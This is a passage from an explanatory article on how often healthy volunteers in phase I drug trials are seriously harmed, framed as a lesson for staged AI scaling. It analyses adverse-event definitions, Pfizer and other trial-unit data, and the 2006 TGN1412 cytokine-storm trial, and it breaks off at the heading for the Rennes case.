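# The safety record of phase I drug trials in healthy volunteers, and what it implies for scaling AI in stages

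## What happens in a healthy-volunteer trial, and what counts as serious harm?

Researchers use phase I trials, the first stage of testing a drug on people, to find out what doses people tolerate and what the body does with the drug. Phase II trials then test for a benefit in a small group of patients, phase III trials weigh benefit against risk in a large group, and phase IV trials monitor the drug after regulators have approved it. For most kinds of medicine, the phase I subjects are healthy volunteers, meaning people without the disease under study, who usually take part for payment and can expect no medical benefit. Researchers raise the dose from one small group to the next and check the results before each increase. Serious harm is rare in the published results, though a few trials have killed or gravely injured volunteers. AI developers who plan to raise the capability of their systems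 in steps, with safety tests in between, are proposing a similar process, so it is useful to know how safe phase I trials have been and why.

Researchers test drugs on healthy people mostly for practical reasons. Patients have other conditions and take other medicines, so a doctor who sees a rash or a raised liver enzyme cannot easily tell whether the new drug caused it. Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* that healthy people are also quicker to recruit. The low doses at the start of a trial would not help a patient anyway. The routine would also be demanding for someone who is ill. In *Over-volunteering in Phase I clinical trials*, Fukase, Bompart and colleagues (2026) describe volunteers who live in a research unit for days or weeks, eat what the protocol allows and give blood repeatedly. The main exception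 is the older, DNA-damaging type of cancer drug, which researchers give only to cancer patients.

### How a trial runs

A typical trial enrols 20 to 80 volunteers, according to Karakunnel and colleagues, and divides them into cohorts of three to six people, each assigned to one dose level. Doctors screen the applicants, admit those who qualify to a research unit, monitor them until discharge and see them again for follow-up. In many trials, some members of each cohort receive an inactive placebo, and in a double-blind trial neither the volunteers nor the staff know who received it. The placebo helps researchers judge which symptoms the drug caused, since volunteers also get headaches and colds without it. The first cohorts take a single dose. If that goes well, other volunteers take repeated doses, often daily, because a drug can build up in the body or cause harm that a single dose does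 not reveal.

Before anyone takes the drug, researchers use animal studies to find the highest dose that caused no observable harm. The human starting dose is usually lower. European guidance bases it on the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, or on the dose at which the drug starts to act. Within each group of volunteers, or cohort, staff may use sentinel dosing, in which one or two people receive the drug first and the rest wait. Staff review the results before giving the next cohort a higher dose, a process called dose escalation. The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) also writes stopping rules in advance, which specify the findings that halt dosing or escalation. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, which covers first trials in people, has separate sections on precautions within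 a cohort, the step between cohorts, data review and stopping rules. It is harder to establish whether these precautions account for the good safety record.

### Serious, severe and drug-related

In trial reports, "serious" and "severe" mean different things, and a reader who treats them as synonyms will misread many of the figures. The standard definitions come from ICH, a body that writes common rules for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. ICH's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) defines an adverse event as any unwanted medical occurrence in a person who has received the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. This includes a cold, or an abnormal blood test in someone who feels well.

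A serious adverse event (SAE) is one that meets at least one of these conditions:

- it kills the person;
- it puts the person in danger of death at the time (an event that might have killed had it been worse does not qualify);
- it leads to hospital admission or a longer stay;
- it leaves lasting or significant disability;
- it is a birth defect.

Doctors should usually also count other important events as serious if they put the person at risk or need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. One example is a convulsion that does not lead to a hospital stay. ICH's current guideline on good clinical practice keeps essentially the same definition.

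Severity means how intense an event is, which many trials grade as 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 or more for severe. A severe event need not be serious. ICH gives the example of a severe headache, which may be agony for an afternoon without causing death, a hospital stay or lasting damage. A mild event can be serious if it leads to a hospital stay, for example if a volunteer faints briefly after a blood draw and feels fine ten minutes later, but a cautious doctor admits them overnight.

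Sponsors must also report some serious reactions to regulators quickly. They have seven days for a fatal or life-threatening reaction and fifteen for any other serious one, provided that the reaction is unexpected and that the sponsor or the reporting doctor suspects the drug. An event counts as drug-related if the investigator or the sponsor judges that the drug caused it or may have caused it. When ICH wrote its definitions, it noted that there were many phrases for degrees of likelihood ("probably", "possibly", "cannot be ruled out") but no standard scale. Whether the drug was the cause is much easier to dispute than whether a volunteer went to hospital, and the people who decide are running the trial or paying for it. A count of all SAEs therefore depends less on judgement than a count of drug-related ones, though it also includes events such as appendicitis and car accidents.

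### An ordinary trial

Most healthy-volunteer trials never make the news. *Characterization of the VHH-Fc construct rimteravimab in healthy adults and patients hospitalized* (Jansen, Bockstal and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one. Rimteravimab is an antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19, built from a fragment first isolated from a llama. Between August and October 2021, a research unit in Groningen, in the Netherlands, enrolled 30 volunteers aged 20 to 63 in three successive cohorts. Eight people in each cohort received one infusion of the drug, at 250 mg in the first cohort, 500 mg in the second and 1,000 mg in the third. The other six volunteers received salt water. The investigators had chosen the doses by modelling, using hamster experiments, laboratory measurements of potency and the drug's behaviour in monkeys or other primates. They did not formally calculate how many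 volunteers they needed. They thought nine or ten people per cohort were enough for a first look because the drug targets a viral protein and had not bound to any human protein in earlier tests.

Twenty-two of the 30 volunteers reported a total of 53 adverse events, 49 of them mild. One person had all four moderate events: a stomach virus, two nose and throat infections, and pain from a procedure. Headache was the most common complaint, affecting eight people. No event was serious or severe, nobody dropped out, and the trial met none of its stopping criteria.

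The drug had a clean result despite the 53 events, which were not confined to the people who took it. Five of the six people on salt water (the placebo) reported events, as did 17 of the 24 on the drug. Those on the drug reported more events each (about 1.9, against 1.2 on placebo). If the drug were the cause, one would expect the number to rise with the dose, but the cohorts reported 20, 12 and 14 events in ascending order of dose. The groups are too small for either comparison to settle much.

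The investigators judged that rimteravimab had caused none of the 53 events. They considered the timing of each event, whether the drug's mechanism could plausibly produce it, and whether another illness or medicine explained it better. Some of the events were bruises where the needle or catheter went in. Taking part in the trial caused these bruises, and so harmed those volunteers very slightly, but they don't count as "drug-related" because the drug itself didn't cause them.

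Jansen and colleagues ran a parallel trial of the same drug in 27 patients in hospital with COVID-19. Only seven patients reported any adverse event, a much smaller share than among the healthy volunteers. Yet two of them had serious events, a clot in the lung and a worsening of chronic lung disease, and the investigators attributed neither to the drug. One patient on the highest dose had a liver enzyme rise to more than five times the upper limit of normal. This event was severe, and the investigators did attribute it to the drug, but it was not serious, since it resolved within the month with no sign of liver damage. So the number of adverse events is a poor measure of danger, and healthy volunteers have few SAEs partly because healthy people seldom need a hospital.

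Finding no harm in 24 people is also weak evidence that a drug is safe. If the drug harms one person in a hundred, about four in five trials of that size would have no cases.

### Most trials are not the first in people

The rimteravimab study was an early test of a new compound, and judging by its enrolment dates, healthy volunteers received the drug before any patient did. A trial that gives a compound to people for the first time is called a first-in-human trial. Most healthy-volunteer trials are of other kinds, and usually test drugs that people have already taken, sometimes millions of people. A bioequivalence trial checks whether a generic copy reaches the same levels in the blood as the original. A food-effect trial gives the drug with and without a meal, and an interaction trial gives it alongside another medicine. Other trials test for one specific hazard. Karakunnel and colleagues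 describe a study in which researchers looked for disturbances of heart rhythm after giving 42 volunteers a 100 mg dose of the diabetes drug ertugliflozin. Later trials in patients used 5 and 15 mg. The researchers found no clinically important disturbances at the higher dose.

Fukase and colleagues estimate that around 90% of healthy-volunteer trials are not first-in-human. They also say that nobody has a clear picture of the number and types of healthy-volunteer trials worldwide, so the figure is best read as an informed guess.

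The UK regulator's published figures are too limited to check the estimate that 10% of healthy-volunteer trials are first-in-human. *Analysis of 4616 clinical trial initial submissions*, by Manfrin, Lee and colleagues, counted the applications that reached the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency from February 2019 to October 2023. Of these 4,616 applications, 761 involved healthy volunteers and 584 were first-in-human. The published counts do not show how many were both, and many first-in-human trials enrol only patients (cancer was the largest disease category). The first-in-human share of healthy-volunteer trials could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the 584 used healthy volunteers, to 77%, if all of them did.

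*Tracking a decade of phase I clinical trials in Italy*, by De Paola, Del Bono and colleagues, found 36 phase I trials between 2015 and January 2025 that enrolled only healthy volunteers. Nine of them, a quarter, were first-in-human, while 15 were bioequivalence trials and 11 were other studies of how a drug behaves in the body. Italy hosts few trials of this kind and may not be typical, but these figures are a reason to treat the claim that first-in-human trials are a minority of healthy-volunteer trials as well supported, and the estimate of one in ten as uncertain.

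Many phase I trials enrol patients, and some healthy-volunteer trials are not purely phase I. The 36 Italian trials in healthy volunteers were 3.4% of the country's phase I total, most of which was cancer research in patients. In the UK, 159 of the 761 healthy-volunteer applications were for later or mixed phases. Applied Clinical Trials' *EMA revises guideline* reported that one trial often combines single doses, repeated doses and a food-interaction part. A register may list such a trial as first-in-human or as something else.

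### Harm per what?

Researchers can calculate a rate of harm using at least five denominators. The rimteravimab trial shows how much these differ in size.

| Denominator | What the rimteravimab trial adds | The question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1 | How often does a trial go wrong? |
| Compounds | 1 | How often does a new drug prove dangerous to the first people who take it? |
| People | 30 | What share of volunteers ever come to harm? |
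| Participations | 30, of which 24 on the drug | What does someone risk by joining one trial? |
| Days of observation | About 2,550, if each volunteer counts for 85 days | How often does harm occur while someone is watching? |

A participation is one person's enrolment in one trial, so a person who joins three trials counts three times. The number of participations equals the number of people in a single trial but exceeds it across many trials, because some volunteers enrol repeatedly for the income. Fukase and colleagues report 225,071 enrolments at Japanese research units from 2004 to 2023. This figure is a sum of yearly totals, so someone who took part in five different years would be counted at least five times. The number of separate people must be smaller, which makes the average risk per person higher than the risk per enrolment.

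Some reviews account for differences in trial length by expressing their rates per 1,000 participants per day of monitoring. This can mislead because the risk changes over the course of a trial. The last antibody sample in the rimteravimab trial came on day 85, long after any reaction to the infusion would have appeared. Each uneventful week of follow-up lowers the daily rate without making the infusion any safer.

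Whether harm is counted per trial, per participation or per compound matters most when injuries come in clusters. A drug that injures all six members of a cohort produces six injured people, one bad trial and one bad compound. The choice also matters when first-in-human trials are pooled with other kinds. Suppose that 10 of 100 healthy-volunteer trials are first-in-human, in line with the 90% estimate, and that one of those 10 gravely injures one volunteer while the other 99 trials cause no serious harm. The rate is then 1% per trial, 10% per new compound and, at 30 people per trial, one in 3,000 participations. All three rates are correct, but the last is so low largely because 2,700 of the 3,000 participations involved drugs that other people had already taken.

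## How often are healthy volunteers seriously harmed?

Roughly three in every 1,000 participations include a serious adverse event, and about one in 1,000 includes a drug-related one. These rates come mainly from trials that Pfizer ran at three research units between 2004 and 2011. Smaller datasets from other units give similar results. Nobody in the Pfizer trials died or had a life-threatening event, and most of the serious events were probably hospital stays. It took researchers several decades to get figures this good, and the older figures are hard to compare with them because they often measure something else.

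### The early surveys

In 1976 Cardon, Dommel and Trumble published a survey of investigators about injuries to their research subjects. Two years later Zarafonetis and colleagues described the significant adverse effects in a phase I programme that tested drugs on prisoners. Both teams found that serious injury was rare. But the investigators surveyed were reporting on their own work, and the prisoners may have had reasons not to report symptoms.

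*Healthy volunteer studies in Great Britain* (Orme, Harry and colleagues, 1989) reports a more systematic survey. The researchers questioned the 459 members of the clinical section of the British Pharmacological Society about drugs they had given to healthy volunteers from October 1986 to September 1987. The response rate was 87.1%, which is high for a survey, and 114 of those who replied did this kind of work. Removing duplicate returns from the same unit left 98 questionnaires to analyse. About 60 members never replied, and anyone whose trial had gone badly had an obvious reason not to. The survey would also have missed any company unit with no member of the society on its staff.

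A French group avoided the problem of non-response by counting every adverse event in its own trials. Its first report covered 24 trials over five years, with 430 men and 5,488 days of follow-up. Nobody died or had a life-threatening event, but there were 20 severe events. Dividing these by the number of men gives 4.6%, while dividing them by the number of days gives 0.36%. The second figure is about 13 times lower, though both describe the same 20 events. Neither is a rate of *serious* events, so comparing the 4.6% with a modern rate of serious adverse events would wrongly suggest that trials used to be far more dangerous.

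Sibille and colleagues (1998), in *Adverse events in phase-I studies*, later reported on ten years of trials at a phase I centre. The 54 trials included 1,015 volunteers, all but 22 of them male, who received 1,538 treatments with 23 drugs or a placebo. Sibille and colleagues warned that life-threatening events were possible. They complained that phase I centres rarely published their adverse events, and urged them to publish at least the severe ones regularly. They also wanted a body such as the World Health Organization to publicise the life-threatening events that health authorities already knew about.

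Researchers in Japan surveyed serious adverse events specifically, including in the *Second survey on serious adverse events in clinical pharmacology studies* (Kikuchi, Fukazawa and colleagues, 2006). Later counts mostly use the same category.

### Pfizer's records

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues published a much fuller count in *The BMJ* in 2015. They used Pfizer's data on each volunteer at its three dedicated phase I units, in Belgium, Singapore and the United States, from September 2004 to March 2011. These units had run 394 trials in healthy volunteers, none involving cancer drugs. The count included trials of drugs that Pfizer later abandoned, which matters because a company has little reason to write up trials of a drug it no longer hopes to sell.

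The 394 trials had 11,028 participations, by 4,620 people, and there were 34 SAEs. According to Penn Today, the university's news site, the study drug accounted for 11 of these and procedures in the trial for another seven. The remaining 16 had nothing to do with either. The arithmetic is simple:

- all SAEs: 34 ÷ 11,028 = 0.0031, or about 3 in 1,000
- drug-related SAEs: 11 ÷ 11,028 = 0.0010, or about 1 in 1,000

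Someone deciding whether to join a trial should probably add the seven procedural events to the 11, because people who don't join avoid the procedures as well as the drug. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives spinal taps as an example of the procedures responsible. Counted this way, the trials caused 18 SAEs in 11,028 participations, or about 1 in 600.

Most of the events were less alarming than the word "serious" suggests. They included chest pain, blurred vision, raised enzyme levels and abdominal cramps, as well as dengue fever and appendicitis, which were unrelated to the drugs. Emanuel's team found no deaths, life-threatening events or permanent disabilities in the 394 trials, so most of the 34 events must have qualified as serious because the volunteer went into hospital or stayed there longer, or because a doctor thought the event medically important.

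Volunteers had 24,643 adverse events, of which 84.6% were mild, 14.4% moderate and 1% severe. There were roughly 250 severe events, about seven times the number of serious ones. 36.3% of participations had no adverse events.

The risk per person is higher than the risk per participation, because many volunteers joined more than one trial. Of the 4,620 people, 2,460 joined only one, so the other 2,160 must account for 8,568 participations, or about four each. If every SAE happened to a different person, then one volunteer in 136 had an SAE during those six and a half years, and one in 420 had a drug-related one. The risk is higher still for someone who makes a living from trials. A person who joins 20 trials, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a drug-related SAE, has about a 2% chance of at least one.

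That calculation assumes that the twentieth trial is no more dangerous than the first, which may not be true, for instance if some harm builds up from one drug to the next. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* notes that little is known about the cumulative risk of joining repeated trials.

More than 100,000 healthy people take part in phase I trials of non-cancer drugs each year. If Pfizer's rates applied everywhere, there would be about 300 SAEs a year worldwide, around 100 of them drug-related. Pfizer is a large company with its own trial units and experienced staff, so the worldwide rate could well be higher.

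Emanuel told Penn Today that claims of high risk in these trials were "essentially without empirical validity". The data support him if "high risk" means that an ordinary volunteer in an ordinary trial is likely to be seriously harmed. But critics usually mean the occasional trial that injures several people at once, and Emanuel himself blamed such cases for the public's fears. A few hundred trials without a disaster are reassuring, but they can't rule out one that happens once in several thousand trials.

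### Do other research units have similar rates?

*A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* (Barton, Cohen and Bush, 2024) is the study most like Pfizer's. It covers trials from 2016 to 2021 at a unit in Leeds, England, where the contract research company Fortrea runs trials for drug makers. It is a preprint, released before peer review, and two of its three authors work for Fortrea. The data come from the final clinical reports of 65 trials with 3,194 participants, 99% of them healthy volunteers. All the trials used the same standard procedures for recording adverse events.

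There were 15 serious adverse events (SAEs), or 4.7 per 1,000 participations. At Pfizer's rate there would have been about ten. Even if the underlying rates were the same, 15 or more would occur roughly one time in 13, so the difference may be due to chance. Over 55% of the participants reported at least one adverse event, and the 5,051 events were milder on average than Pfizer's. Investigators graded 90.1% of them as mild and 0.4% as severe.

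A smaller, more recent count comes from Nistor, Fernandes and colleagues at ICON, another contract research company. Their paper, *Analysis of adverse events in early phase trials*, pooled 16 studies that took place in Europe during 2023, with 648 participants, but did not state how many of them were healthy. Two participants had SAEs, neither related to the drug, and nobody died. One of the SAEs was mild, another example of an event that was serious without being severe.

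Nistor and colleagues gave the SAE rate as 0.5%, dividing the two cases by the 370 people who had any adverse event. Dividing by all 648 participants gives 0.31%, the same as the Pfizer rate. The match is a coincidence, because with only two cases, one more would have raised the rate by half.

### Published trials and a median of zero

Pfizer, Fortrea and ICON run trials professionally, so their safety records may be unusually good. *Risks of phase I research with healthy participants* (Johnson et al., 2016) covers a broader sample. Johnson and colleagues searched five databases for phase I trials published between January 2008 and October 2012. They included trials that enrolled healthy participants and reported both the number enrolled and figures for adverse events, including serious ones. They excluded "challenge" studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. This left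 475 trials with 27,185 participants, more than twice as many as in the Pfizer data.

For each trial, the team calculated the number of SAEs per 1,000 people in the treatment group per day of monitoring. The median across trials was zero, with an interquartile range of zero to zero, so at least three-quarters of the trials reported no SAEs. The result for severe events was the same.

The review's median of zero is compatible with Pfizer's rate of 3 in 1,000. The average trial in the review had 57 participants. At Pfizer's rate, a trial of that size would have about 0.18 SAEs on average, so around 84% of such trials would have none, and the median would be zero. It would still be zero at a rate of 5 in 1,000. The median describes a typical trial, whose safety is not in dispute, and a few very bad trials would not change it. One of the 475 trials could have injured every participant without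 affecting the median.

The zero for severe events is harder to reconcile with Pfizer's records, which show roughly 250 severe events, or 22 per 1,000 participations. At that rate, a trial with 57 participants would have had more than one on average, yet at least three-quarters of the published trials reported none. Severe events may cluster, with one volunteer reporting several, which could explain part of the difference. Grading probably explains another part. The Leeds unit recorded about 20 severe events among 3,194 participants, or 6 per 1,000. At that rate, about 70% of trials with 57 people would have none, which is close to what Johnson and colleagues found. Some of the difference may also come from articles that omit severe events. Johnson and colleagues called for more transparency about trials that never reach a journal.

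Milder harm was common in the published trials. The median trial had 1,147 mild and moderate events per 1,000 participants, and the middle half of trials ranged from about 650 to 1,730. Johnson and colleagues concluded that phase I trials cause mild and moderate harm but carry a low risk of severe harm.

Studies that deliberately infect people, which the review excluded, also seem to have few serious events. *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* (Adams-Phipps, Toomey and colleagues) covered 308 such studies from 1980 to 2021, with 15,046 infected or exposed participants. It found that SAEs were rare in the studies that reported on them. But many studies did not report the relevant safety data, so this is weaker evidence than the Pfizer count.

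### The rates side by side

The table shows the counts as events per 1,000 participations. The rows for severe events are comparable with each other, but not with the rows for SAEs.

| Record | Trials | Participations | What the researchers counted | Events | Per 1,000 participations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer units, 2004–2011 (Emanuel and colleagues) | 394 | 11,028 | SAEs | 34 | 3.1 |
| | | | Drug-related SAEs | 11 | 1.0 |
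| | | | Severe events | about 250 | 22 |
| Fortrea, Leeds, 2016–2021 (Barton and colleagues) | 65 | 3,194 | SAEs | 15 | 4.7 |
| | | | Severe events | about 20 | 6 |
| ICON, Europe, 2023 (Nistor and colleagues) | 16 | 648 | SAEs | 2 | 3.1 |
| | | | Drug-related SAEs | 0 | 0 |
| French group, first five years | 24 | 430 | Severe events | 20 | 47 |
| Trials published 2008–2012 (Johnson and colleagues) | 475 | 27,185 | SAEs | median only | 0 in the median trial |

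The three records with a usable count of serious adverse events total 51 events in 14,870 participations, or 3.4 per 1,000. Two-thirds of those events come from the Pfizer study, so pooling adds little to its findings.

The British drug industry uses a much lower figure for drug-related SAEs. According to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry put the incidence at around 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, in its guidelines for phase I trials. That is a fifth of Pfizer's rate. At the lower rate, Pfizer's units would have had about two drug-related SAEs instead of 11. If the events were independent, the probability of a gap that wide arising by chance would be about 1 in 50,000.

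Chance alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two figures. The industry may have defined "serious" or "drug-related" more narrowly, its surveys may have missed events, or Pfizer's investigators may have been more willing than most to attribute events to the drug. The Pfizer figure is safer to use because Emanuel's team published the events and participations behind it.

### Why the counts differ

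Pfizer recorded 2.2 ordinary adverse events per participation, Leeds recorded 1.6 and ICON recorded 1.4. Pfizer's drugs are unlikely to have been that much harsher. The number of headaches recorded depends on how often staff ask, how long they keep asking and whether they write down every answer. These practices affect SAE counts less, because a unit can hardly overlook a volunteer who goes to hospital. This is one reason to trust comparisons of SAEs more, even though there are far fewer of them.

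Trial length also affects how many events are recorded. The published trials had a median of 46 mild and moderate events per 1,000 participants per day and 1,147 per 1,000 participants in total, which suggests that investigators typically monitored people for about 25 days. A unit that specialises in long trials will record more events per participation than one that specialises in short trials, including more events unrelated to the drug.

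The volunteers also differed. The French volunteers were almost all men, and at Pfizer's units 80% of women reported an adverse event, compared with 62% of men. A similar drug tested today in a mixed group would therefore probably produce more reports. Pfizer's volunteers with a history of drinking alcohol were also more likely to report an event than those without (69% against 60%).

The drugs have changed as well. *Healthy participant safety in early phase clinical trials* (2026) describes healthy volunteers increasingly taking part in trials of monoclonal antibodies, nucleic acid drugs and the less toxic kinds of cancer drug. Few such products existed when the French group began counting, and the Pfizer study excluded cancer drugs. Barton and colleagues found no significant difference in adverse events between biological drugs, the class that includes antibodies, and conventional small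 molecules. They also found no significant difference between drugs taken by mouth and those given by a route that bypasses the gut, such as injection. The Leeds team pointed out that people tend to regard biological drugs and non-oral routes as risky.

These results are somewhat reassuring about antibodies, but they concern the number of adverse events, nine in ten of which were mild. A class of drug could cause fewer mild events, such as headaches, than another and still be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

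### Are first-in-human trials more dangerous?

Barton and colleagues found that first-in-human trials had significantly fewer adverse events overall than other trials, although one would expect testing an untried compound to be riskier than testing a generic copy. They used negative binomial regression, a method for analysing counts that vary more than simple chance would predict, to relate the number of events to the route of administration, the type of drug and whether the trial was first-in-human.

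The Leeds team's result probably reflects the fact that people who take less of a drug report fewer side effects, rather than the safety of new drugs. Many volunteers in a first-in-human trial take one very low dose, while those in later trials may take an effective dose every day for two weeks, or take it alongside a second drug. The team did not include the dose or the number of doses among the three features it tested.

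It is also of little use for judging serious harm, because there were only 15 SAEs across all 65 trials, too few for a useful comparison between first-in-human trials and the rest. The Pfizer study's rate of 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the kinds of trial that Pfizer's units ran, so the rate in first-in-human trials could be higher.

A direct answer would need data from many first-in-human trials, separate from other trials, and first-in-human trials accumulate slowly. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 of the 16 trials of this type that Bayer's cardiovascular pharmacology department had run since 2006, but these included only 370 men who had taken a drug. At Pfizer's average rate, a group that size would be expected to have 0.4 drug-related serious adverse events. Even if the true rate were several times higher,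 the group might have none.

### How many serious events would have happened anyway?

Assessors judged that 16 of Pfizer's 34 SAEs were unrelated to the drug or the procedures. That is 1.5 per 1,000 participations, a first estimate of the background rate, which is how often similar people would have a serious medical event over the same few weeks if they weren't in a trial.

An estimate of that size is believable. If Pfizer's volunteers were observed for about 25 days each, as in the published trials, the 11,028 participations add up to some 750 years of observation. Roughly one young adult in 1,000 develops appendicitis each year, so we would expect about one case among the volunteers in that time. Once infections, accidents and faints are included, a total of 16 events is not surprising.

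The background rate for volunteers should be lower than for the general public, because doctors turn away anyone with a worrying test result. *How to Optimize Healthy Volunteer Screening and Enrolment in Clinical Trials* reports that 31.9% of applicants to 30 phase I trials failed screening, most often because of abnormal laboratory results or their medical history. Only 7.4% of the people in that study were over 50. However, volunteers who live in a research unit have doctors close by, who may send them to hospital for a pain they would have slept off at home.

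But this estimate relies on someone's opinion about whether the drug caused each event. Volunteers on placebo provide a check that does not depend on opinion, because the drug cannot have caused their SAEs. Four of the 16 unrelated SAEs in the Pfizer trials happened to people on placebo. Turning this into a rate requires the number of participations on placebo, which the coverage of the study does not include but which can be roughly estimated. Placebo was part of 143 of the 394 trials. In Bayer's 12 trials, 126 of the 496 men, or about a quarter, received placebo. If the share was the same in Pfizer's 143 trials, and they were of average size, then about 1,000 participations were on placebo.

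Four SAEs in 1,000 placebo participations would be a rate of 4 per 1,000, compared with 3 per 1,000 for the other 30 SAEs in about 10,000 participations on the drugs. This difference isn't good evidence that people on placebo had more serious events, because the placebo rate rests on four events and a guessed denominator. If half the volunteers in those trials had received placebo, the rate would fall to 2 per 1,000. The comparison does suggest that much of the total of 3 per 1,000 is background, and that the drugs add an amount too small to see by simply comparing the two groups.

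Ordinary adverse events are common enough to compare between active drugs and placebo. In the French group's first five years, the incidence was 15.3% on active drugs and 7.4% on placebo, so about half of the events reported on active drugs might have happened anyway. Barton and colleagues compared the mix of mild, moderate and severe events in the drug and placebo groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.139). But there were only about 20 severe events in total, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest excess of them.

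Some of the background adverse events come from the conditions of the trial. Nearly 20% of the adverse events at Pfizer's units occurred on the first day, and one proposed explanation is that volunteers had just given up cigarettes, alcohol and coffee, as the rules require. The data only partly support this. Drinkers reported more events than non-drinkers, but smokers and non-smokers reported them at the same rate, 64%, although smokers would be expected to report more if stopping were a cause.

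The excess over placebo is in principle the best measure of the drugs' effects, because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of cause, but SAEs are too rare to measure it reliably with the data available. Suppose the true rates were 2 per 1,000 on placebo and 3 per 1,000 on drugs, a difference equal to Pfizer's rate of drug-related SAEs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 39,000 participations in each group, around seven times as many in total as Emanuel's team had. Until someone collects that much data, the figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on the judgement of the people who decided which 11 events to attribute to the drug.

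## What happened in the trials that went badly wrong?

Nobody died in Pfizer's 394 trials, so they reveal little about how trials cause deaths. That evidence comes from hospital reports and official inquiries into a few trials. The two best documented took place in London in 2006 and in Rennes, France, in 2016. The London trial left six men critically ill within a day of their first dose. In Rennes, one man died and four others had neurological injuries after several days of repeated doses. Both were first-in-human trials that regulators had approved.

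### TGN1412 (London, 2006)

TGN1412 was an antibody that TeGenero, a small German company, hoped to use against leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the white blood cells called T cells. T cells normally need two signals to become active, one through their main receptor and one through CD28. TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone, so TeGenero called it a "superagonist". In animals it mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and TeGenero saw no toxic or inflammatory effects.

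TeGenero based its starting dose on tests in monkeys. The highest dose that had caused them no observable harm was 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, once a week for four weeks. Adjusting for body size gives an equivalent human dose of about 16 mg/kg, and the customary tenfold safety margin reduces that to 1.6 mg/kg. The company chose 0.1 mg/kg, a five-hundredth of the monkey dose. Later cohorts were to receive 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg.

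The calculation behind this seemingly cautious start assumed that monkeys would react to the drug as people do, and it left out how strongly the drug might act on human cells. Later estimates suggested that the lowest planned dose, 0.1 mg/kg, was enough to occupy about 90% of the CD28 receptors on a person's T cells, which made its effect close to that of a full dose.

Parexel, a contract research company, dosed the first group on 13 March 2006 at its unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital. Six men aged 19 to 34 received the drug and two received salt water. The fullest account is *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the public hospital doctors who took over the men's care. The doctors had no ties to either company.

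Staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. and started a new one every ten minutes, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first. Each lasted three to six minutes. The earliest severe headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so staff would have finished at least five of the eight infusions before anyone had a severe headache. All six men who received the drug had back pain within 95 minutes. If staff had given the drug to one man and waited two hours, they would have seen the reaction in time to spare the other five.

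The men first developed headaches, back pain, shivering, vomiting and diarrhoea. After about four hours their blood pressure fell, and their temperatures then reached 39.5 to 40°C. At five hours one man showed signs of respiratory failure. The drug had set off a "cytokine storm", a flood of the proteins that immune cells use to trigger inflammation. The median level of one of these proteins, TNF-alpha, rose from about 3 picograms per millilitre of blood to 1,760 within an hour and 4,676 within four.

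The trial unit gave the first steroids, which suppress inflammation, about five and a half hours after the infusions. It had sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, as the protocol required, so doctors did not have the results as the men got worse. One man needed a ventilator after 12 hours. The unit moved him to intensive care, and the other five followed four hours later. All six had failing kidneys, inflamed lungs and abnormal clotting. Their blood had almost no lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, whereas in animals the drug had temporarily raised lymphocyte counts.

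All six men survived. They spent between 4 and 21 days in intensive care, where all six needed dialysis and two needed ventilators. Parts of the worst-affected man's fingers and toes died. Over the next month, five of the men had trouble concentrating and finding words. The two men on placebo had no such reaction, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. Regulators tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination and no error in how it had been made or given, which leaves the drug itself as the cause.

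The six men received their infusions ten minutes apart, at 1/500 of the dose that had been harmless in monkeys. Some later accounts make the trial sound more reckless than it was. Karakunnel and colleagues, for example, write that the men received the drug simultaneously and at the highest dose that had been harmless in animals.

### Why the animals gave no warning

TeGenero had a reason to trust its tests in monkeys. HealthDay's *'Cytokine Storm' May Explain U.K. Clinical Trial Disaster* reported a month after the trial that researchers had expected the drug to affect monkeys and humans similarly, because CD28 was thought to be identical in both. One early explanation for why humans reacted differently was a small difference in the part of the receptor that crosses the cell membrane. Messmer still gives that explanation in *Seeking Ways to Ensure Participant Safety in First in Human Studies*,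 a blog post for the contract research company PPD.

Later work at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control pointed instead to which cells carry the receptor. Humans have many effector memory T cells, which have encountered an infection before and can release cytokines quickly. These cells keep CD28 on their surface in people but lose it in the monkeys TeGenero used, so in the monkeys the drug could not attach to the kind of cells that did the damage in the six men. This also explains why the 500-fold margin gave so little protection. A safety margin depends on the animal showing the same harm at some higher dose, and no dose would have produced a storm of this kind in these monkeys.

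A test on human cells could have revealed the danger. In *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, Stebbings and colleagues (2007) fixed the antibody to a surface in various ways and exposed human white blood cells to it. The cells released large amounts of cytokines. The researchers called the disaster a failure of preclinical safety testing, but they designed their tests after the trial, when they knew what to look for.

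The starting dose in the London trial failed to protect the volunteers, and the trial did not use sentinel dosing. An expert group appointed by the British government later recommended sentinel dosing for trials of this type, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. Dose escalation could not have helped, because the harm came at the first dose in the first cohort.

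### BIA 10-2474 (Rennes, 2016)

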